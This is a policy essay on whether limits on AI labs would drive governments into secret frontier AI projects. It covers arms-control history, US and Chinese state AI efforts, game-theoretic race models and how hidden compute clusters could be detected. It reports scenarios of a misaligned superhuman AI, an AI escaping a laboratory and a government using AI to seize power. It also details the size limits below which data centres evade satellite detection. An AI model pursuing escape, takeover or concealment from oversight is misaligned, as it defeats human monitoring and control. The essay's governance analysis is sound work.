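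The American renunciation and the recombinant DNA moratorium both held without inspection, so inspection alone cannot explain these results. American officials gave up weapons they thought they could do without, and biologists postponed experiments they expected to resume soon. Influential people in the Soviet Union valued biological weapons much more, and the convention gave outsiders no way to check on the Soviet programme.

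Inspections might have made a large difference in the Soviet case. When British and American experts first visited Biopreparat facilities in January 1991, they left more suspicious than they arrived, although their hosts tried to mislead them. A similar visit to Sverdlovsk in 1979 could have exposed the programme a decade earlier. But while nuclear inspectors can measure plutonium, biological inspectors often have to work out how a laboratory's staff intend to use ordinary equipment, so inspectors at Sverdlovsk would have needed records and interviews as well as a tour of the buildings.

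A country that has ended its weapons work also has trouble proving it. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons facilities that were becoming cancer laboratories. Zilinskas reports that Petrovsky complained the visit was superficial. Soviet officials could still suppose that the weapons work had moved to universities and companies, and visiting the old facilities could not rule that out.

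Frontier AI is closer to the Soviet case than to the recombinant DNA moratorium, because armies want it and a military model can look much like a commercial one. AI developers also have less need to publish than academic biologists, since a company can sell access to a model without disclosing its training methods.

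## Whether governments would race without any limits on labs

No law limits how fast American labs may improve their models. Basu summed up the terms of September's White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If limits on labs are what make governments race, the US government should have had little reason to race so far. China is a less clear test of this because American export controls have restricted its labs' access to chips since 2022.

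The US government has been racing anyway, mostly by helping companies go faster. But the backfire argument specifically predicts that governments will build frontier models themselves and hide the work.

### American plans modelled on the Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people at every mental task). The commission was worried about China, not about American regulation. The strictest federal rule at the time, from a 2023 executive order, only required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests.

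The commission wanted the government to give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts and priority for scarce supplies, rather than run a secret state programme like the Manhattan Project. Congress has not publicly created the programme the commission proposed, but its defence bill for 2026 told the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence.

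President Trump made the same comparison on 24 November 2025, when he signed the order that launched the Genesis Mission. The order told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models for science, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. A month later the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The analogy is also misleading in these two cases because both plans were public and relied on private companies.

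The Genesis Mission is meant for science, but the Department of Energy's computers could also train a general-purpose model. In October 2025 the department announced a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips would take about 13 days to perform 10^26 operations, the compute threshold in California's SB 53. A frontier programme would also need experienced researchers, training data and a lot of compute for experiments. Still, the government is acquiring some of the necessary hardware, and no limit on companies prompted it to do so.

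### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

For now, American military and intelligence agencies get their most capable general-purpose models from companies. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for the national laboratories that look after the country's nuclear weapons. That summer the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Court filings in June 2026 revealed that a government version of xAI's Grok had run inside Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, during the war with Iran. A Pentagon official said Maven had supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

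Early in 2026 Anthropic, one of these suppliers, refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for "all lawful purposes", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Instead, the Pentagon ended the contract and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A federal judge blocked most of that designation in March and ruled the blacklisting illegal in August, but an appeals court left part of it in force for certain military systems. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

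The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with its competitors. OpenAI reached a deal within hours of the break, and xAI and Google were already supplying models. As far as the public record shows, the Pentagon did not train a frontier model of its own. This suggests that it would rather buy models than build them, but losing one supplier is a much weaker test than a law that stopped every American lab from improving its models. Under such a law, the Pentagon could not get a better model by switching to another American lab.

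The threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that a government that wanted better models than the law allowed could also order a lab to keep working for it in secret, or exempt that work from the law. This would be faster than building a state laboratory, because the companies already have the researchers, chips and code. A secret programme might therefore begin as a classified project at OpenAI or Google.

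American intelligence agencies also help the labs compete by briefing them on China's AI. One current and two former US officials confirmed the previously undisclosed briefings, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on China's AI* (2026). Global Times' *China expresses serious concern over CIA aid to US AI firms* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry accused American intelligence of blurring the boundary between security and competition. The government was secretly helping private companies race even though nobody had limited those companies.

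### Proposals to own the labs

Several American politicians and commentators proposed in 2026 that the government should own part or all of the leading AI companies:

- President Trump wanted to give Americans equity in firms such as OpenAI, having already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, notes that no legal mechanism existed for the plan.
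- Sam Altman floated the idea of leading AI companies giving American sovereign funds 5% of their equity, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, a stake.
- Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own 50% of the large AI companies.
- Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called for full nationalisation, because he considers AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

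The proposals differ mainly in how much control the government would get. A 5% stake would bring in money but give the government little power over research, while full ownership would let it set the pace. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both "hard" nationalisation and "soft" versions such as equity stakes, because officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support.

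None of these plans is for a secret programme, and none was a reaction to limits on the labs. R Street links the latest interest in nationalisation to Anthropic's warning that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. If more powerful models make governments want more control, the labs could end up under state direction even if nobody slows them down, and a slowdown might postpone that.

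### What China is known to be doing

The Chinese government's support for AI is large and mostly public. In January 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. After a joint investigation with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that leading Chinese developers are absorbing heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. Both committees are openly hostile to Beijing, but the claim is not surprising, because American labs also lose money and receive official help.

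China also has state-backed AI laboratories, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In 2021 the Beijing academy announced WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. These laboratories publish much of their work, and companies such as Moonshot, Z.AI and Alibaba have since overtaken them. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes the competition between Chinese AI companies as brutal, which is hard to reconcile with a single national project.

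The Chinese military also depends heavily on the private sector. CSET found in 2021 that most companies supplying it with AI equipment were private technology firms founded after 2010, not state-owned arms makers. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the military had adapted a freely available model from the American company Meta for military use. The United States put Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. The House report has an annex on Zhipu and the military's Cyberspace Force. These links show that the military wants commercial AI, but not that it is secretly training better AI.

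One known effort is both secret and run by the state. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) says that the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service, has made evading controls on AI technology a national priority. The paper cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. Restrictions did lead to secret state action in this case, since the ministry would have nothing to evade without them. But the aim is to obtain chips, and the restrictions came from a rival, as with China's lithography project.

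Claims that Beijing is secretly racing to superintelligence are speculation, and the available evidence about Chinese beliefs suggests otherwise. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not AI far beyond it. A government that shared this view would have less reason to start a crash programme.

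That view may be changing. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown. Three days later Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Fear of superintelligence could make Beijing more willing to accept limits, but could also convince officials that they must build it first.

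A secret Chinese state project would also have to compete for chips with the Chinese companies that Beijing is trying to help. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that in 2027 the United States will have about 7 times as much installed compute as Chinese firms can use if Washington takes a lenient approach to controls, and 12 times as much if it enforces them strictly.

### No known secret project at the frontier

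There is no public evidence that any government is secretly running a frontier AI project. The strongest known models all come from companies. Some governments fund model development openly, as the United Arab Emirates does with its Falcon models, but those are not at the frontier.

The public might not know about such a project, since outsiders learned the scale of Biopreparat only from defectors. The lack of evidence is a stronger reason to doubt that there is a large programme that has run for years than a small one that began in 2026. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. If Chinese companies then stopped releasing their best models, outsiders would find it harder to tell commercial secrecy from a military programme.

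### How the law leaves room for one

Laws that regulate AI companies mostly do not cover governments' own military and intelligence work. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on a system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as defence ministries. If a contractor also sold its system for civilian use, the Act would apply to that system. The Act's rules for general-purpose models usually would not cover a state laboratory's models anyway, because they apply to models on the European market.

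The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened an international convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover matters relating to national defence. Governments also need not apply it when they use AI to protect national security, though they must still respect international law and their own democratic institutions. The United States has signed the convention, but China has not.

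The revenue tests in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are designed for companies. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Neither state could do much more on its own, because American states generally cannot regulate federal operations without permission from Congress.

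| Rule | A government's own secret model | A company's secret model for its government |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exempt if only for military or national-security use | Exempt on the same condition |
| Council of Europe convention | Outside it if for defence, and optional if for national security | The same |
| SB 53 | Not covered if the project is federal | Covered if the company is large enough, except where the law strictly conflicts with a federal contract |
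| RAISE Act | Not covered if the project is federal | Probably much the same as in California |
| White House accord | No commitments | The company's voluntary commitments apply, with no legal penalty for breaking them |

Trump signed the White House accord, but its commitments apply to the companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", but he did not say that it would also watch the Pentagon.

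These exemptions do not cause secret programmes. Governments wrote them to protect defence work they were already doing, and the rules that work is exempt from do not limit the speed of development. But if legislators changed the same laws to slow development and kept the exemptions, the fastest legal way to continue frontier research would be to do it for the military.

### Two ways to read the evidence

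One view is that governments are already racing, so limits on labs cannot be the cause. The US and Chinese governments both made AI a strategic priority, funded it and put it to military use while their own labs were free to develop it as fast as they could. Governments this committed might eventually build their own frontier models, whatever happened to the labs.

On the other reading, governments support the labs because the labs give them what they want, and would start their own programmes only if a law held the labs back.

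Limits on labs are responsible only for the secret government programmes that would not have started without them. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of starting a secret frontier programme without limits and a 70% chance with them, and that limits remove 40% of the danger from open development. Limits would then do more harm than good only if a secret programme was more than four times as dangerous as all open development without limits. If limits instead raised the chance from 5% to 50%, they would do more harm than good even if a secret programme was only nine-tenths as dangerous. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

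The American evidence fits the second reading better. The US government is pushing hard for faster AI, but it has relied on companies even for nuclear laboratories and wartime targeting, and it went to other companies when Anthropic refused its terms. This makes the backfire argument more plausible for limits that bind every lab but exempt the military. It doesn't show that the government would build its own frontier lab if it lost the companies' help. The government might accept slower progress, or be unable to recruit enough of the right people.

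Several observations would help to tell the two readings apart:

- If the Department of Energy or the Pentagon began training general-purpose frontier models while companies remained free to improve theirs, limits on labs could not be the reason.
- Military contracts could reveal earlier preparations. A government that demanded copies of model weights and the right to train them further would be reducing its dependence on the labs before any slowdown.
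- After a limit on every lab took effect, a sudden rise in classified AI budgets, chip purchases and the hiring of pretraining researchers would support the backfire argument, as long as the government had not planned the increase beforehand.
- If a law let companies keep building better models for the military and the government still set up its own laboratory, a lack of supply would be a poor explanation.
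- In China, researchers could watch what happens after the new American chip rule takes full effect on 17 February 2027. If Beijing moved scarce chips from companies to state laboratories, that would suggest that holding companies back can push the work into the state. If the state laboratories had been growing just as fast before the rule, it would not.

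## Whether a hidden race is more dangerous than an open one

The backfire argument assumes that secret AI development is more dangerous than open development. This seems likely, because outsiders cannot correct mistakes they never hear about. In some mathematical models of technology races, though, competitors take fewer risks when they do not know how much progress their rivals have made. Secrecy may therefore increase the danger when it hides safety problems from outside experts but reduce it when it hides progress from rivals.

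### What outsiders would no longer see

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's founder, guessed that the public typically heard of a new AI capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected the leaders of a company that could build artificial general intelligence to lengthen that delay, because publicity would cause a backlash, spur on competitors and perhaps get the project shut down. He predicted that a few dozen people would then have to judge whether the newest systems were trustworthy, and that a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously.

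Kokotajlo thinks the company would tell the president early, so that the president would see any employee who exposed the project as a traitor. Officials would hesitate to consult outside scientists, since any of them might leak. He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman AI with the wrong goals, run by people who believe it has the right ones. Even if the AI did what those people wanted, they could use it to take over the government. Kokotajlo is not confident in this forecast, but companies already keep some models to themselves, as Anthropic did with Model 2.

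He proposes that companies give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use, and publish their safety cases for anyone to criticise. He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into analysing the safety cases and looking for misalignment. The range is a guess, and 10,000 people who can only question a model may learn less than ten who can read its training records. A classified programme could admit ten researchers with security clearances, but it could not admit 10,000 outsiders.

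Secrecy also weakens the commercial reasons for making a model safe. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that companies make the models they sell safer partly to protect their reputation and please customers. Their own staff may use versions that never refuse a request, and may connect them to code and computing clusters that customers cannot reach. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that companies often fix problems once the public notices them, and the public cannot notice problems with a model it never sees. Stix and colleagues acknowledge there is little public evidence about how companies treat their internal models. They expect many of the same problems would arise if a government project took over the work.

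A hidden project could also pull ahead quickly. In a hypothetical example from April 2025, algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year, but AI systems doing the research raise that to ninefold, so progress that used to take a year takes six months. Outsiders who judged by released models would be preparing for the wrong systems. METR's later findings at Anthropic make the example look realistic.

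Governments that cannot see a rival's work have to guess, and they may guess too high. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of long-range missiles in the 1950s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that it had four, while they had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think an honest Soviet account might have prevented the race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and unless it had ordered most of them before 1961, it decided to build them after learning how few the Soviet Union had.

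Better information may also fail to calm a rival that interprets it differently. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other, and that even within one government, planners, analysts and scientists interpret the same actions differently.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote down a simple model of a race in which each team can go faster by being less careful. It has four variables:

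- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, differences in capability matter more than cutting corners.
- *s* is the safety a team chooses, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.
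- *n* is the number of teams.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*), or win by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ. The leader has to be careless enough that overtaking it is not worth the risk, so it sets *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead is larger than *e*.

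If two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9, the leader chooses a safety of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the laggard's capability is 0.2 instead, the larger lead lets the leader choose a safety of 0.8, and the chance falls to 20%.

If each of two teams knows only its own capability, the equilibrium safety level is *c*/(1 + *e*), capped at 1. The leader therefore chooses 0.5 in both cases, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Hiding the gap makes the close race much safer and the lopsided one more dangerous.

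Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the chance of disaster for two teams is:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (µ) | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest, because a team that might be far ahead or far behind has little reason to gamble. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to that condition, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Frontier labs now know much more about what they can do, so the last two columns are more relevant. In those columns, secrecy lowers the risk in two rows, raises it in one and makes no difference in the other.

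Moving the race from companies to governments would probably change how hostile the competitors are and how many there are, as well as what they know about each other. If two open competitors with enmity 0.5 became two secretive ones with enmity 1, the risk at µ = 1 would rise from 42% to 67%, entirely because of the higher enmity. But a race with fewer competitors is usually safer. Five open companies with enmity 0.5 would also face a 67% risk, so replacing them with two hostile, secretive governments would leave the risk about the same. At µ = 2, that replacement would reduce the risk from 45% to 33%. The inputs are invented, but the results show that hostility and the number of competitors can matter more than secrecy.

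### When luck also matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, which depends on a number *m* they call decisiveness. If one of two teams leads by *d*, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)). When *m* is 0 the winner is random, and when *m* is very large even a tiny lead is enough to win.

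With enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, the open race is safer when *m* is below about 6, and the secret race is safer above that. At *m* = 6, a team that leads by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. At this value or lower, luck matters enough that cutting corners gains a team little, so even close rivals in an open race stay fairly careful. In a secret race, weak teams still cut corners, and some of them win by luck. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly concludes that a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

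Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low in new fields and high in the last stages of a race. AI has probably become more decisive since they wrote in 2023, because companies can better predict what extra compute will achieve. If AI takes over the research, a small lead could also grow quickly. Openness about progress would then be safest early in the race and riskier near the end.

Historical cases offer some support for both effects. In October 1957 the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite, Sputnik, and the United States sped up its delayed programme and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear bombs in secret and did not set off such a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their results, so the cases do not test those results.

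For AI, the most important assumption in both models is that a team keeps its lead. If a rival steals the leader's model, a lead of 0.8 can shrink to 0.1. If the teams are enemies and know the lead has shrunk, the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 90%. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave spying out of their model, though they mention an estimate that it sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called it "quite plausible" that China would steal an American company's model weights. He also points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. An AI programme like that would lose outside scrutiny, and its rivals would still know about it.

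Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's safety affects the risk, but an AI could escape from any team's laboratory before anyone has won. Emery-Xu and colleagues have solved a version in which the loser's carelessness adds to the danger too. In that version, the risk rises whatever the teams know, because each team receives less of the benefit of its own caution.

### When regulating a race helps

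*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies a race that lasts many rounds. Careful developers pay for safety and move at speed 1, while careless ones save the money and move at a higher speed, *v*, but lose everything with probability *p*. Others start carefully and then copy their opponent's previous move. Over time, developers imitate whoever earns the most.

Suppose the race is short and the final prize is worth far more than any income along the way. Two careful developers share the prize. Two careless ones reach it *v* times as fast but lose it with probability *p*, so caution is better for both if *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But a careless developer who competes with a careful one takes the whole prize, so caution spreads without regulation only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%.

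| Chance that carelessness ends in a setback | What developers choose | What would benefit them all | Effect of enforcing caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Speed | Speed | Harmful, because it delays the benefits |
| 33% to 78% | Speed | Caution | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Caution | Caution | Unnecessary |

With more competitors, the range in which regulation helps extends upwards, because at least one of them is likely to be careless. In a long race, where income earned along the way matters more than the prize, developers can be too cautious, and stricter monitoring can leave them worse off.

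The most important assumption for AI is that the harm falls on the developers. Han and colleagues get the same thresholds for a short race if the competitors share the damage, but they do not count harm to people outside the race, which an AI beyond its developers' control could also cause. Suppose a disaster harmed the public by ten times the value of a safe race. Speed would then be better overall only if 1.5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* was greater than 1, so the risk *p* would have to be below about 4%. Developers would still choose speed at any risk up to 78%, so regulation would help at risks between about 4% and 78%.

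If the loser could steal a copy of the winner's AI, each side would have less to gain from rushing, but the copy would have the same faults as the original.

Exposing a secret programme would do little to deter corner-cutting in a short race of this kind. A developer who is caught cutting corners loses that round's income but can still win the prize. Han and colleagues found the same result when a developer who was caught also lost its income from every later round. A penalty would have to threaten the prize to deter a government that expects AI to decide who leads the world.

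### Why rivals refuse inspections

Rival governments could prevent a hidden race by letting each other's inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why they seldom do. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own government attack. The two sides cannot make a deal if one needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely allow. If inspections carried no such risk, one side could let the other see everything, and they could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat.

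Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it had nothing to hide but feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. A country that refuses to open its AI laboratories might likewise be protecting secrets unrelated to a banned project.

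The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around the problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, but then realised they could not accept them on their own territory. They later proposed close inspection of a single production plant, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Neutral inspectors and better satellites can also ease the trade-off, according to Coe and Vaynman.

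AI looks hard to control through arms agreements. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies and found that arms control almost never succeeds when a technology has many uses and its military and civilian forms look alike. They expect AI to fall into this "dead zone" because inspectors would have to examine the code to learn what a system was for. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, even though governments could then respond only after a violation had done its damage. A response that late would be little use against an AI that nobody could withdraw. Their pessimism applies less to limits on chips, which inspectors might count without reading code, though a rival could also use a list of data centres to choose what to attack or sabotage.

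Coe and Vaynman's argument depends on inspectors learning something their government does not already know. What inspectors could learn matters even more for AI than for missiles, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole model, whereas an inspector cannot obtain a missile just by visiting the plant. But if that government's spies have already stolen the weights, an inspection reveals little more, and the inspected state has less reason to refuse it.

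Their theory also treats a violation as something a government chooses to do. But a government could sincerely report that its AI was under control and be wrong. To check, inspectors would have to study the model itself, and that is the access a government would least want to give.

Secrecy can also stop rivals from reaching a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When being first is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between the two is the right size. Rivals who hide their progress cannot easily tell how large that gap is.

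### Evidence that could settle the question

Accident records are little help, because secret programmes also hide their accidents, as the Soviet Union did after the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. AI companies could provide better evidence if embedded evaluators recorded how long each lab tests a model before its staff start using it. If labs cut testing when they learn that a rival has caught up, openness does the harm that Armstrong and colleagues describe. If they cut it most when rivals stop disclosing their progress, worst-case guesses about those rivals are the bigger danger.

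In the mathematical models, competitors who cannot see each other still know the odds, so they should sometimes overestimate their rivals and sometimes underestimate them. Governments could check this by comparing their past intelligence estimates of foreign AI with what later turned out to be true. If agencies consistently overestimate their rivals, as the US Air Force did in the 1950s, the models make secrecy look safer than it is.

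A company could measure the value of outside scrutiny by giving a model to independent researchers after its own staff have finished testing it. The number of serious faults that only the outside researchers found would be a rough estimate of how many a closed programme would miss.

Evidence about espionage might matter most. If intelligence agencies usually know how far foreign laboratories have got, secrecy is unlikely to make rivals more careful, but it still excludes outside experts who might catch a programme's mistakes.

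## Whether a government could hide a frontier AI project

Governments can learn about a rival's secret AI project from spies, satellite images, sales records and defectors. A frontier project needs electricity, buildings, skilled researchers and thousands of advanced chips, and each of these leaves traces. How much the traces reveal depends on the project's size and on whether the government running it wants to hide the project itself or only its purpose.

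A government could hide a data centre's purpose much more easily than the data centre itself. A ministry could train frontier models in a well-known data centre and say it was forecasting the weather. Epoch AI, which maps large AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, sometimes cannot tell who is using a site even after analysing it thoroughly. Unless an agreement let inspectors in, other governments would need spies or leaks to find out what the chips were being used for.

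### Buildings and electricity

AI chips give off so much heat that most large AI data centres have cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI's analysts look for this equipment, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. By 3 December 2026 they had found data centres holding an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be between 30% and 79%. They are most likely to miss sites that draw less than 100 megawatts (MW). The result is impressive given that they rely mostly on public sources, but most of the companies they study have little reason to hide their data centres.

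*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that smaller sites are harder to detect. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and with 100 it has no distinctive features.

The best evidence for the 10 MW limit is a test of software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that concealment could keep larger sites from being found. They think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would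 be difficult.

Electricity records would be of limited help in finding a hidden AI project. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and so do many smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Investigators would also need help from local utilities, and a government hiding a project could forbid the utilities to give it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an improvement in chips' energy efficiency of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a site that needs 10 MW today would need about 4 MW for the same computing power in two years.

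### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for data centres. When they wrote, more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI, so most of those a search found would be irrelevant. Chips come from fewer than 20 factories, so inspectors could count new ones there and follow them to registered data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex.

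The chips already in use are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the other 4.5 million but leave about a million unaccounted for. But inspectors can't locate a chip just by knowing who owns it.

Smuggling into China shows how many chips can get past a weaker system. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news investigations accounted for nearly 300,000. The total depends heavily on how much smuggling comes to light, and Epoch AI's central assumption of about 25% draws on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud.

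Those chips got through controls that Beijing had no wish to enforce. If China joined an agreement and admitted inspectors, they might find many of the chips in ordinary data centres, since reselling them is legal there. Some supporters of a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development informally guess that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would still escape monitoring.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could together locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The other 1.5% would have been about 330,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the world's stock is growing quickly. A discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A* mentions a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance that the project is discovered. That would be 1.5% of a world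 stock of 100 million.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway growth in AI capability. That estimate depends on how many new algorithms reach the secret project. Algorithms spread more easily than chips, so the group's plan would strictly limit algorithmic progress and let the monitored projects advance mainly by adding compute.

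### What a hidden cluster could do

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. Suppose a government hid 10,000 of them and ran them for a year at 40% of their top speed:

10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.25 × 10^26 operations

That is more than Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 Claude models, according to Kaplan. A government could therefore carry out one large training run at a site that satellites might miss.

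| Hidden H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Operations in a year | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.25 × 10^25 | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.25 × 10^26 | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 1.25 × 10^27 | 4 weeks |
| 500,000 | 500 MW | 6.2 × 10^27 | 6 days |

Beyond the training run itself, a research programme needs compute to test ideas and to use the finished model. If the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, OpenAI's share of 10% to 15% was 2.2 to 3.3 million. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would be less than half a percent of that, and a ten-month training run would leave almost none of the cluster's compute for experiments. So the government would have to steal a good training recipe or get its own right the first time.

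A cluster of 500,000, the upper end of the guess about unmonitored chips, would be not far short of a leading lab's. Epoch AI says 660,000 H100-equivalents was comparable to what xAI had at the end of 2025. The backfire argument holds only if a project can be both large enough to matter and small enough to hide, and the available estimates are too wide to tell whether one exists.

Developing new algorithms takes much less hardware than training a frontier model. Researchers used fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, according to a 2025 study by Peter Barnett that Scher cites in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could run more than 1,000 such experiments at once.

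But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations help more at some scales than at others. Barnett also studied only innovations used in successful models, while a research programme must also spend resources on ideas that fail. A small secret laboratory could produce many promising ideas but would struggle to tell which were worth using.

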